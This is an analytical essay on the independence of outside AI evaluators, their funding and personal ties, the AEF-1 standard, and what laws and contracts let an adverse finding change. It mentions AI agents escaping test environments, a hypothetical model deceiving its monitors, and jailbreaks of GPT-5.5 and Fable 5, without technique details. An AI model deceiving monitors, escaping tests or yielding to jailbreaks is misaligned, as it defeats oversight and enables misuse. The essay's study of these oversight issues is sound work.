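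Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell. Gyges is sure METR would never resell its tokens but thinks they would fetch many millions of dollars. Gyges argues that an organisation that refuses cash but takes tokens isn't independent, even if it is behaving ethically.

The objection to free tokens is weak when METR uses them to test the company's own model. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and making METR pay would only send charitable donations to the company under examination. Free tokens for METR's general research and engineering are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. METR could publish the market value of these tokens so that readers can judge the size of the gift.

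### Donors who own AI shares

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Bass (2026) claimed on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because of its donors. Bass said that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held Anthropic stock worth more than $7.7 billion and was the overwhelming funder of the organisations around Anthropic.

METR's account of its funding contradicts the claim about the payroll. Its donor list doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the large grant-maker that Moskovitz funds. The list includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED.

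Gyges describes a less direct funding link between Coefficient Giving and METR, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient had funded the programme, and METR's recent funding includes $10 million from it. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND had a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The $10 million is two-thirds of what METR told donors it could use in 2026, so the link would matter if Gyges is right, though METR has many other donors.

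Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also on METR's list, deserve the same scrutiny. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, were among the investors Anthropic named when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. Either may have sold his shares since.

Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside METR's staff, has a more direct connection. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood was therefore investigating OpenAI with money from a grant-maker whose main funders had invested in OpenAI's chief competitor. If this connection had any effect, it would have made the report harsher on OpenAI.

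A donor's shares could lead an evaluator to soften a report only if the donor cared about the share price, the evaluator wanted to please the donor, and the report could move the price. Donors who have given their shares to a foundation can't spend the gains on themselves. But a foundation with more valuable shares has more to give away, so evaluators as a group can expect bigger budgets if the AI companies prosper. Stan puts the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and writes that it depends on two stock-market listings. An evaluator that has received none so far may still hope for some of that money.

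Donor lists could make evaluators' independence easier to judge. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the date and amount of each large donation on its *Support us* page, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR's page names donors without giving amounts, so readers can't tell which ones METR relies on most.

### Colleagues, friends and spouses

People move between AI companies and evaluators in both directions. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR when Curi wrote about the field in September. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), one of two critiques by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, describes more cases. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to its release document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote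 a report for Transluce that evaluated how models, including GPT-4o, behave around mental health.

While METR was assessing how fast Anthropic was improving its models, one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. This is more worrying than a past job there, because a former employee might feel loyal to old colleagues or resent them, but an applicant has a clear reason to please the company. METR disclosed the talks, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them, but readers still can't tell whether they affected the work. Taking the evaluator off the assessment would have removed that doubt.

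The best-known personal tie concerns the Hugging Face investigation. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. This fits the public dates, since METR published its findings on 26 August and Axios reported the appointment on 9 September. But boards usually approach candidates some time before announcing an appointment, and METR didn't say when OpenAI first approached Christiano. The marriage may matter more from now on, because METR is assessing OpenAI's largest training run while Christiano sits on the board. METR could address this by keeping the investigator off that work.

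Gyges describes similar ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees once held senior jobs at Coefficient. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and METR's staff probably would too by that standard.

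AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models. Barnes adds that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore needs to hire people who might otherwise work at the companies, and has to compete for them.

This is a good reason to hire former employees, who know where to look, but not a good reason to let someone assess a company while discussing a job there. METR has about 35 employees, according to the figure Gyges cites, so it could usually assign someone else, though that person might know less about the subject.

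### The hope of another invitation

The evidence that dependence affects reports is strongest for evaluators' need to stay on good terms with the companies. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations had influenced some of their drafting and redactions. Gyges writes that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice", but ranks METR's need to stay on good terms with Anthropic as the least of its problems.

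The evaluators stood by their findings, and their worry wasn't purely selfish because it was partly about outside scrutiny in general. But an evaluator can keep every conclusion and still choose a milder example or omit a quotation. Readers wouldn't notice, and the evaluator might not consider it bias.

So far, METR has not lost access for criticizing companies. In May it faulted the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report, and in October Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. OpenAI took METR on for further work less than three months after the Hugging Face report. But METR's findings did not stop either company from doing something it badly wanted to do, so nobody yet knows how a company would treat an evaluator whose findings did.

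An evaluator can reduce its dependence a little by publishing results itself. SecureBio has published some results from its pre-release tests independently of the developers, including for GPT-5.5, and plans to do so again when that would help transparency. It would still need an invitation to test the next model before release.

### Bak-Coleman and the Forum's standard

The evaluators Transluce and SecureBio helped draft the rules on independence and conflicts of interest that they now apply to themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published these rules as the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. SecureBio helped develop the standard and has adopted it.

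Bak-Coleman's first critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), is about the Forum's twelve members. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that create supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, was once METR's chief operating officer, now sits on its board, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and worked for a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charities paid for the environmental inspectors.

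Bak-Coleman borrows his standard from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff must write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. He thinks such an outsider would trust it less, even if each person involved is honest and has sold any shares.

His map of connections shows that the field is small and closely linked, as the field's defenders accept. It can't show how much influence each link carries, and a former job at OpenAI differs from a current shareholding. But he is right that appearances matter. Readers can't check the evidence that companies redact, so they have to trust the evaluator, and a tie to a company can lower that trust even if it never affected the evaluator's report.

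The second critique is about AEF-1 itself. The standard is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy that leading medical journals use is about one page. Bak-Coleman finds no sign that the standard's writers drew on the large literature about conflicts of interest, and about a third of its 39 references are to their own work. The table compares the five loopholes he alleges with the standard's provisions as he quotes or describes them.

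| Alleged loophole | What AEF-1 provides | Does the criticism hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers | The checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors | Yes, for the checklist. A general duty to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation" could still cover them |
| Control by a competitor | Section 2.2 rules out organisational or financial control by the company under evaluation. Evaluators must disclose a competitor's equity stake | Yes. The standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor's control |
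| Family, friends and colleagues | Specific treatment of direct equity held by a spouse or dependant, plus the general duty | Partly. A sibling's shares or a spouse's board seat would depend on the general duty |
| Future access as a means of pressure | No specific remedy | Yes, but no disclosure rule could remove this pressure |
| Donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies | The general duty | Largely. The duty could cover a stake the evaluator knew about, but evaluators may not know what their donors own |

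The general duty makes the standard stronger than its checklist. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch his examples. METR's disclosure of the job talks shows how the duty and the checklist can work together. METR truthfully recorded that nobody on the team was working for Anthropic at the same time, and told readers about the talks anyway. But a general duty works only when the evaluator thinks to apply it, and Cunningham's previous job at OpenAI does not appear in the checklist for the Frontier Risk Report.

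The gap over employment would be easy to close. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats an interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add a question about job offers.

Goodfire shows why an evaluator's ties to a company's competitors matter. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the shares, the Forum's AEF-1 standard would require Goodfire to disclose them but would still allow it to do the work. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a part-owner could gain from a harsh report on its rival or from seeing the rival's methods. The Forum's later open letter is stricter than AEF-1 and excludes evaluators that any frontier AI company owns or governs. American heart specialists have a rule between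 these two, which lets a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

OpenAI has also reportedly been interested in buying Goodfire. A purchase would breach section 2.2 by bringing Goodfire under OpenAI's control. But the section's wording would allow Goodfire to keep assessing OpenAI during any talks, when Goodfire's owners would have much more to gain from OpenAI's goodwill than a single job applicant would.

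Most of the loopholes are real, and the Forum could close several of them by adding a page of questions. But the loopholes don't establish Bak-Coleman's harsher conclusion that companies have "clearly captured" the evaluations, because that would require evidence about the evaluations' findings.

### The complaint about effective altruism

Critics in Washington also object to evaluators' beliefs. Curi reports that they have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much AI safety work. The complaint came up in September, while the White House was resisting calls for new rules. Some White House officials also have a separate objection: they think the evaluators are too close to the leading companies.

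The complaint about effective altruism is mainly about a shared outlook, in particular the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It would apply just as much to an evaluator of Meta that had donors from the movement but no friends or former colleagues at the company. An official who doubts that belief might reasonably worry that such an evaluator would read ambiguous evidence as alarming, while a company's friends would be expected to make the opposite mistake.

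The two objections overlap at Anthropic because some of the movement's largest donors invested in the company and Karnofsky went from the movement's main grant-maker to a job there. A critic can fairly raise both points about METR's work at Anthropic, but would need different evidence to show that METR is lenient with OpenAI.

A shared outlook is probably the biggest influence on which questions evaluators ask. METR says its purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which leaves many everyday harms to others. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

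People who fear an AI catastrophe don't all agree about the companies. Gabriel Alfour, who shares that fear, argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that evaluations have ended up helping the companies. Support for independent evaluators also extends beyond people who fear catastrophe. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about such fears; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League; and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency.

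### Whether ties have changed any findings

Bak-Coleman, Gyges and Bass mostly cite cases of who knows, pays or might employ whom. None of these cases involves a favourable finding that proved wrong because of such a tie. The Hugging Face investigators' admission is the closest to direct evidence, and it concerns drafting and redaction. In the spring pilot, METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend, though a careful evaluator with no ties might have done the same.

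Some evidence weighs against serious bias. METR said publicly that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the most informative evidence. A seriously biased evaluator would have been unlikely to volunteer either point. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk was low, and an evaluator could be tough on details but still too ready to accept the conclusion that matters most to the company.

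The critics also predict opposite errors. Gyges expects METR to be too gentle with Anthropic, while Bass thinks a network of groups around Anthropic promotes alarm because alarm advertises the product. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could please both a worried campaigner and an investor waiting for the company's shares, so nobody can infer METR's motives from the high estimate alone. METR also published several lower estimates, which an evaluator trying to inflate the result would have had good reason to leave out.

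Medicine has much better evidence on whether sponsorship biases results. Bak-Coleman links to a Cochrane review which found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. The reviewers could compare many studies with different sponsors. In AI, two evaluators with different ties to the companies seldom answer the same question about the same model, and companies often redact the data that would explain a disagreement. The lack of proven bias in AI evaluations is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't any.

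Government testers could provide a comparison, since taxpayers fund them and they don't need donors with AI shares. They aren't fully separate from nongovernmental evaluators, though, because the UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders.

### Possible remedies

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to start with. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of evaluation reports published before AEF-1, found that most left out crucial context such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access. Canada's industry department, ISED, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators flag potential conflicts. Evaluators could also have someone else check their disclosures. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would cost little compared with METR's budget and would test the accusation properly.

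But disclosure leaves the conflict in place, and most readers can't work out how much to discount the report. Recusal is better where an evaluator has other qualified staff. Temporarily barring staff from taking jobs at companies they have assessed would deal with the most worrying moves, but it would also make hiring harder for evaluators, which already compete with those companies for staff.

With pooled funding, no single company would pay an evaluator directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to provide the first money. But the Forum is the companies' own association. If it also chose who received the grants, an evaluator would no longer need to please Anthropic or OpenAI individually, but might need to avoid annoying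 the industry as a whole. The companies could instead supply the money and let an outside board choose the recipients.

Public money would remove the industry from that decision. METR already gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But a government that wants its country's companies to win a technological race could cut the budget of an evaluator whose report slowed them down. A mixture of public money and donations would make an evaluator less dependent on any one source.

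None of these funding schemes stops a company from choosing a friendly evaluator. Assigning evaluators to companies would, and Anthropic has proposed a version of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would combine accreditation and funding in a single independent body, so that companies would no longer select the firms that test them. Assignment would also do the most to keep evaluators from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back, though companies would have to accept whichever evaluator they were assigned.

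Someone would also have to decide which evaluators are qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors under the White House accord. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and could gain if accreditation were required, but the accord does leave the question open. In Europe, the AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Strict rules against past ties to the companies would reduce the number of eligible people, and evaluators are already short of staff.

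Companies could use several evaluators at once without waiting for a new institution or a law, but this helps only if the evaluators differ. Three non-profits with the same donors, the same friends and the same view of AI risk could all make the same mistake. METR and Accenture would be a better pair, despite Accenture's weaker claim to independence. Accenture's commercial interests might lead it to play down a problem that METR would report, but an Accenture engineer with a different outlook might challenge an inference that METR's staff would all accept. For the comparison to work, both would need enough access to study the same question and the right to publish their disagreements.

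## What an adverse finding can change

Even an evaluator with no ties to a company can only report what it finds, and someone else has to delay, repair or withdraw the model. If an evaluator working inside a company learns from the training records that an unreleased model has repeatedly deceived the systems that monitor it, company rules and private contracts determine most of what happens next. The law applies at only a few points.

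### Whom the evaluator may tell

The evaluator would normally take an adverse finding to the company's own staff first. This works well for small technical faults, such as the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring that METR's David Rein found and Anthropic quickly patched. A fault in how the company trained its main model is harder to deal with, because fixing it might mean repeating weeks of expensive training, and the managers who would have to agree also have a release date to meet.

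If the managers do nothing, the evaluator can go to the committee of independent directors that the accord requires. But the accord sets the committee no deadline and gives it no express power to stop a release. The directors may also be in a weak position. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the accord requires. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could order safety measures, including halting a release. Transluce will give the committee its full, unredacted report, so a serious finding would reach people who can act on it. It is less clear that the committee could stop OpenAI's own staff from using an unreleased model.

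An evaluator's contract can make it hard to report an adverse finding to a government. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to keep confidential information secret and get written approval before publishing. One excerpt allowed disclosures required by law or court order if the evaluator tried to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Under those terms, an evaluator couldn't warn an official just because a danger seemed urgent. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, and they are a year older than its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, so the newer contracts may be less restrictive.

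In some places, a developer's own employees have better protection than an evaluator's staff. The Illinois law that requires outside audits also bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from disclosing violations. That ban probably wouldn't cover an evaluator's staff, because they don't work for the developer.

The evaluator's right to tell the public varies by contract. METR's embedded team at Anthropic could publish its analysis of the deception without permission, though Anthropic could cut confidential details. Transluce couldn't publish results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, like the one in this example.

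### What "voluntary" means

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, so a company that ignored its auditor's findings would break its promise but probably wouldn't violate a law or a contract. The evaluator's confidentiality agreement is a contract, however, and the company could sue if the evaluator breached it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is fairly accurate. He also told reporters that it was "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times, but courts can normally enforce a constitution.

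A voluntary promise could acquire legal consequences if a company made false claims about keeping it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls, and no auditor had, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive. But the FTC would be punishing the false statement, so a company that admitted to ignoring its auditor would face little risk under the same rule.

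### The White House's follow-up

On the day of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead it, alongside FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

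The Force's announced job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. That description doesn't include policing the companies, so the Force doesn't appear to be the ten-person board, which was still only an idea at that point. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no budget or statutory authority. An evaluator could presumably bring it a finding, but the Force couldn't order a company to act on it.

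Its members do have powers from their other jobs. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and Stan reported in early October that formal demands would follow within weeks. These demands can cover material that an evaluator has promised to keep secret, so they might reveal more about the summer's incidents than the published reports did. They might also make evaluators more cautious about what they write down, now that METR is under investigation along with two companies it has assessed.

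The White House has said little about giving the accord legal force. The text says this may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported the next day that the administration was considering it. Trump did ask Congress on 29 September to write the term "super intelligence" into law, according to Basu.

### How companies kept earlier promises

The closest precedent is the set of commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. Companies received credit only for public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files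 that make up a trained model.

A company that scored zero on this rubric may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and some of the 11 may have protected their weights well. But outsiders couldn't tell those companies from any that had done nothing. The accord has the same weakness, because a company can share its auditor's report only with its board.

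A developer can withdraw even a more specific promise, as Anthropic did. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training or delay releases if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to do this unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while its competitors carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

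That argument may well be right, but it could have been made just as easily in 2023. By 2026 models were far more capable, and keeping the promise had become much more likely to hurt Anthropic. An evaluator who reports that Anthropic has crossed one of its own thresholds can no longer point to a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do. The same may happen to the accord, whose first real test will be a finding that makes compliance expensive.

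### What the state laws require

In California, the developer might already have to report the deception in the example to the state. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer is a "critical safety incident" if the model does it to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours under the New York and Illinois laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An evaluator's warning could therefore start the 72-hour period, even if the evaluator's contract prevented it from reporting the incident to the state itself.

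Neither California nor New York requires outside audits. A 2025 analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new profession of AI auditors time to grow. The final law requires only that a developer's public report disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any" in the words of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so a company that uses none can still comply.

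Illinois is the first state to require an audit. From January 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor will check whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials would therefore learn of a finding even if the company's managers and directors wanted to ignore it.

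The attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. The fines alone are unlikely to make a company withdraw a profitable model.

The audit also depends on what the company has promised in its own safety framework, which the law requires it to write and follow. The attorney general would have a case if the auditor found that the company had broken its framework, but much less basis for one if the auditor thought the framework itself was too weak. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complied with California's similar rule by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms.

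Bullock thinks the Illinois audit provisions are well designed but expects them to work badly in practice. Companies will choose and pay their own auditors, which invites the "evaluator shopping" that Anthropic warned about. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules where such standards are missing. He thinks a state government can't run a complicated technical programme for companies based elsewhere.

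### Federal and European powers

Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan have proposed a federal alternative. Their draft Great American AI Act would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and let it license auditors, set rules on their conflicts of interest and revoke their licences. The draft would address much of Bullock's complaint about Illinois. In July they introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

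Bullock found that the original draft let the agency penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but left unclear what would happen if the auditor found the company's safeguards inadequate. This was a serious gap, because a company could cooperate fully with the audit and then disregard the result. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix this.

The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development. If Congress passed it in that form, the Illinois audit might never take effect, and a federal duty with no clear consequence attached could replace a weak state one. The proposal also has opponents on the right. Representative Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

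The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the results raise serious concerns, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, to restrict the model's availability or to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

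These powers settle who must respond, but only for part of the risk. They chiefly concern models on the European market, so the Commission would have trouble using them against a model that a company used only in its own offices in California. An evaluator would still need the right to tell the Commission what it found, unless the Commission asked first.

### Two findings and their consequences

Developers have changed safeguards and documents several times in response to outside findings. Such findings led OpenAI to revise its tests of gpt-oss, and Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research after criticisms from METR. Two cases from 2026 came closer to testing whether a finding can stop a model.

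In April, the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, which would give users general access to the model's cyberattack skills. OpenAI changed the safeguards and released the model. The company said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak, but the institute couldn't properly test that version.

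The finding clearly made a difference, since OpenAI repaired a serious weakness before releasing the model to the public. But OpenAI alone decided that the repair was good enough. An evaluation is incomplete until the evaluator has tested the repair, and letting the institute do that might have required only a short delay.

The other case concerns Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected security organisations. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic,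 *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic disputes that the finding was serious. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It also says the government's own testers considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. A senior official attributed the controls to Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If the official was right, Anthropic's response did more to trigger the controls than the finding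 itself.

The government acted within three days of the release, with no new law and no agreed standard of danger. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime that relies on powers not designed for AI and gives the company no due process. Under Anthropic's own classification, a universal jailbreak like the one in GPT-5.5 is the most worrying kind, and a narrow one like Amazon's is much less so. Yet the narrow jailbreak led to a model being offline for nearly three weeks. The outcomes differed partly because OpenAI had fixed its fault before release, and partly because the British institute could only advise, while the US government could give orders.

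Amazon is also an unusual outsider because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Transformer had reported a further $5 billion investment in April. Gabriel Alfour said he had never heard of an external evaluation forcing a company to restrict a model. Fable 5 comes close to being such a case, but a government forced the restriction, and it relied on Amazon's researchers.

Anthropic concluded that the industry needs a common way to judge jailbreaks. It proposed scoring each one on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to draft the scoring system. An agreed scale would make it harder for companies to dismiss serious findings and for governments to overreact to minor ones.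 However, the system covers only misuse, so it would not help judge a finding that a model deceives its developer.

### Publicity, investors, customers and insurers

Where nobody can order a company to act, an evaluator has to rely on the company's other reasons to respond, most obviously publicity. The companies signed the accord after a summer of alarming headlines, and Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But most of those headlines were about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. A finding that a model had deceived its monitors, with no victim and half the evidence redacted, would be much easier to ignore.

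Investors have more leverage when a company is about to sell shares. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus included a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American securities law lets investors sue a company that misleads them, which gives the company good reason to disclose serious problems. An adverse finding could therefore end up in a prospectus. But after disclosing it, the company could carry on much as before, and the warning would help protect it from lawsuits.

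The threat of another shutdown may worry investors more. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement over Fable 5 as a fragile truce. A company that could suddenly lose its best product has a financial reason to let evaluators find the product's faults before an official does.

Customers give developers reasons both to strengthen safeguards and to loosen them. A business that builds its work around a model doesn't want to lose access to it for three weeks. But customers also notice when a safeguard blocks a harmless request, while few will ever see the rare attack it prevents. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's unusually cautious safeguards would frustrate users and accepted this at launch, but a company losing customers to a more permissive rival might not. Customers also have little influence over a model they don't yet use.

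Insurers could in principle do better by charging more or refusing cover after a bad audit, as they might for a building that failed a fire inspection. But nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the long records of fires that fire insurers can draw on. The worst outcomes would also cost far more than any company or insurer could pay, so the premium would reflect only part of the danger. And an insurer has reason to care about an audit only if a court might later make the company pay for the harm, which Bullock considers uncertain.
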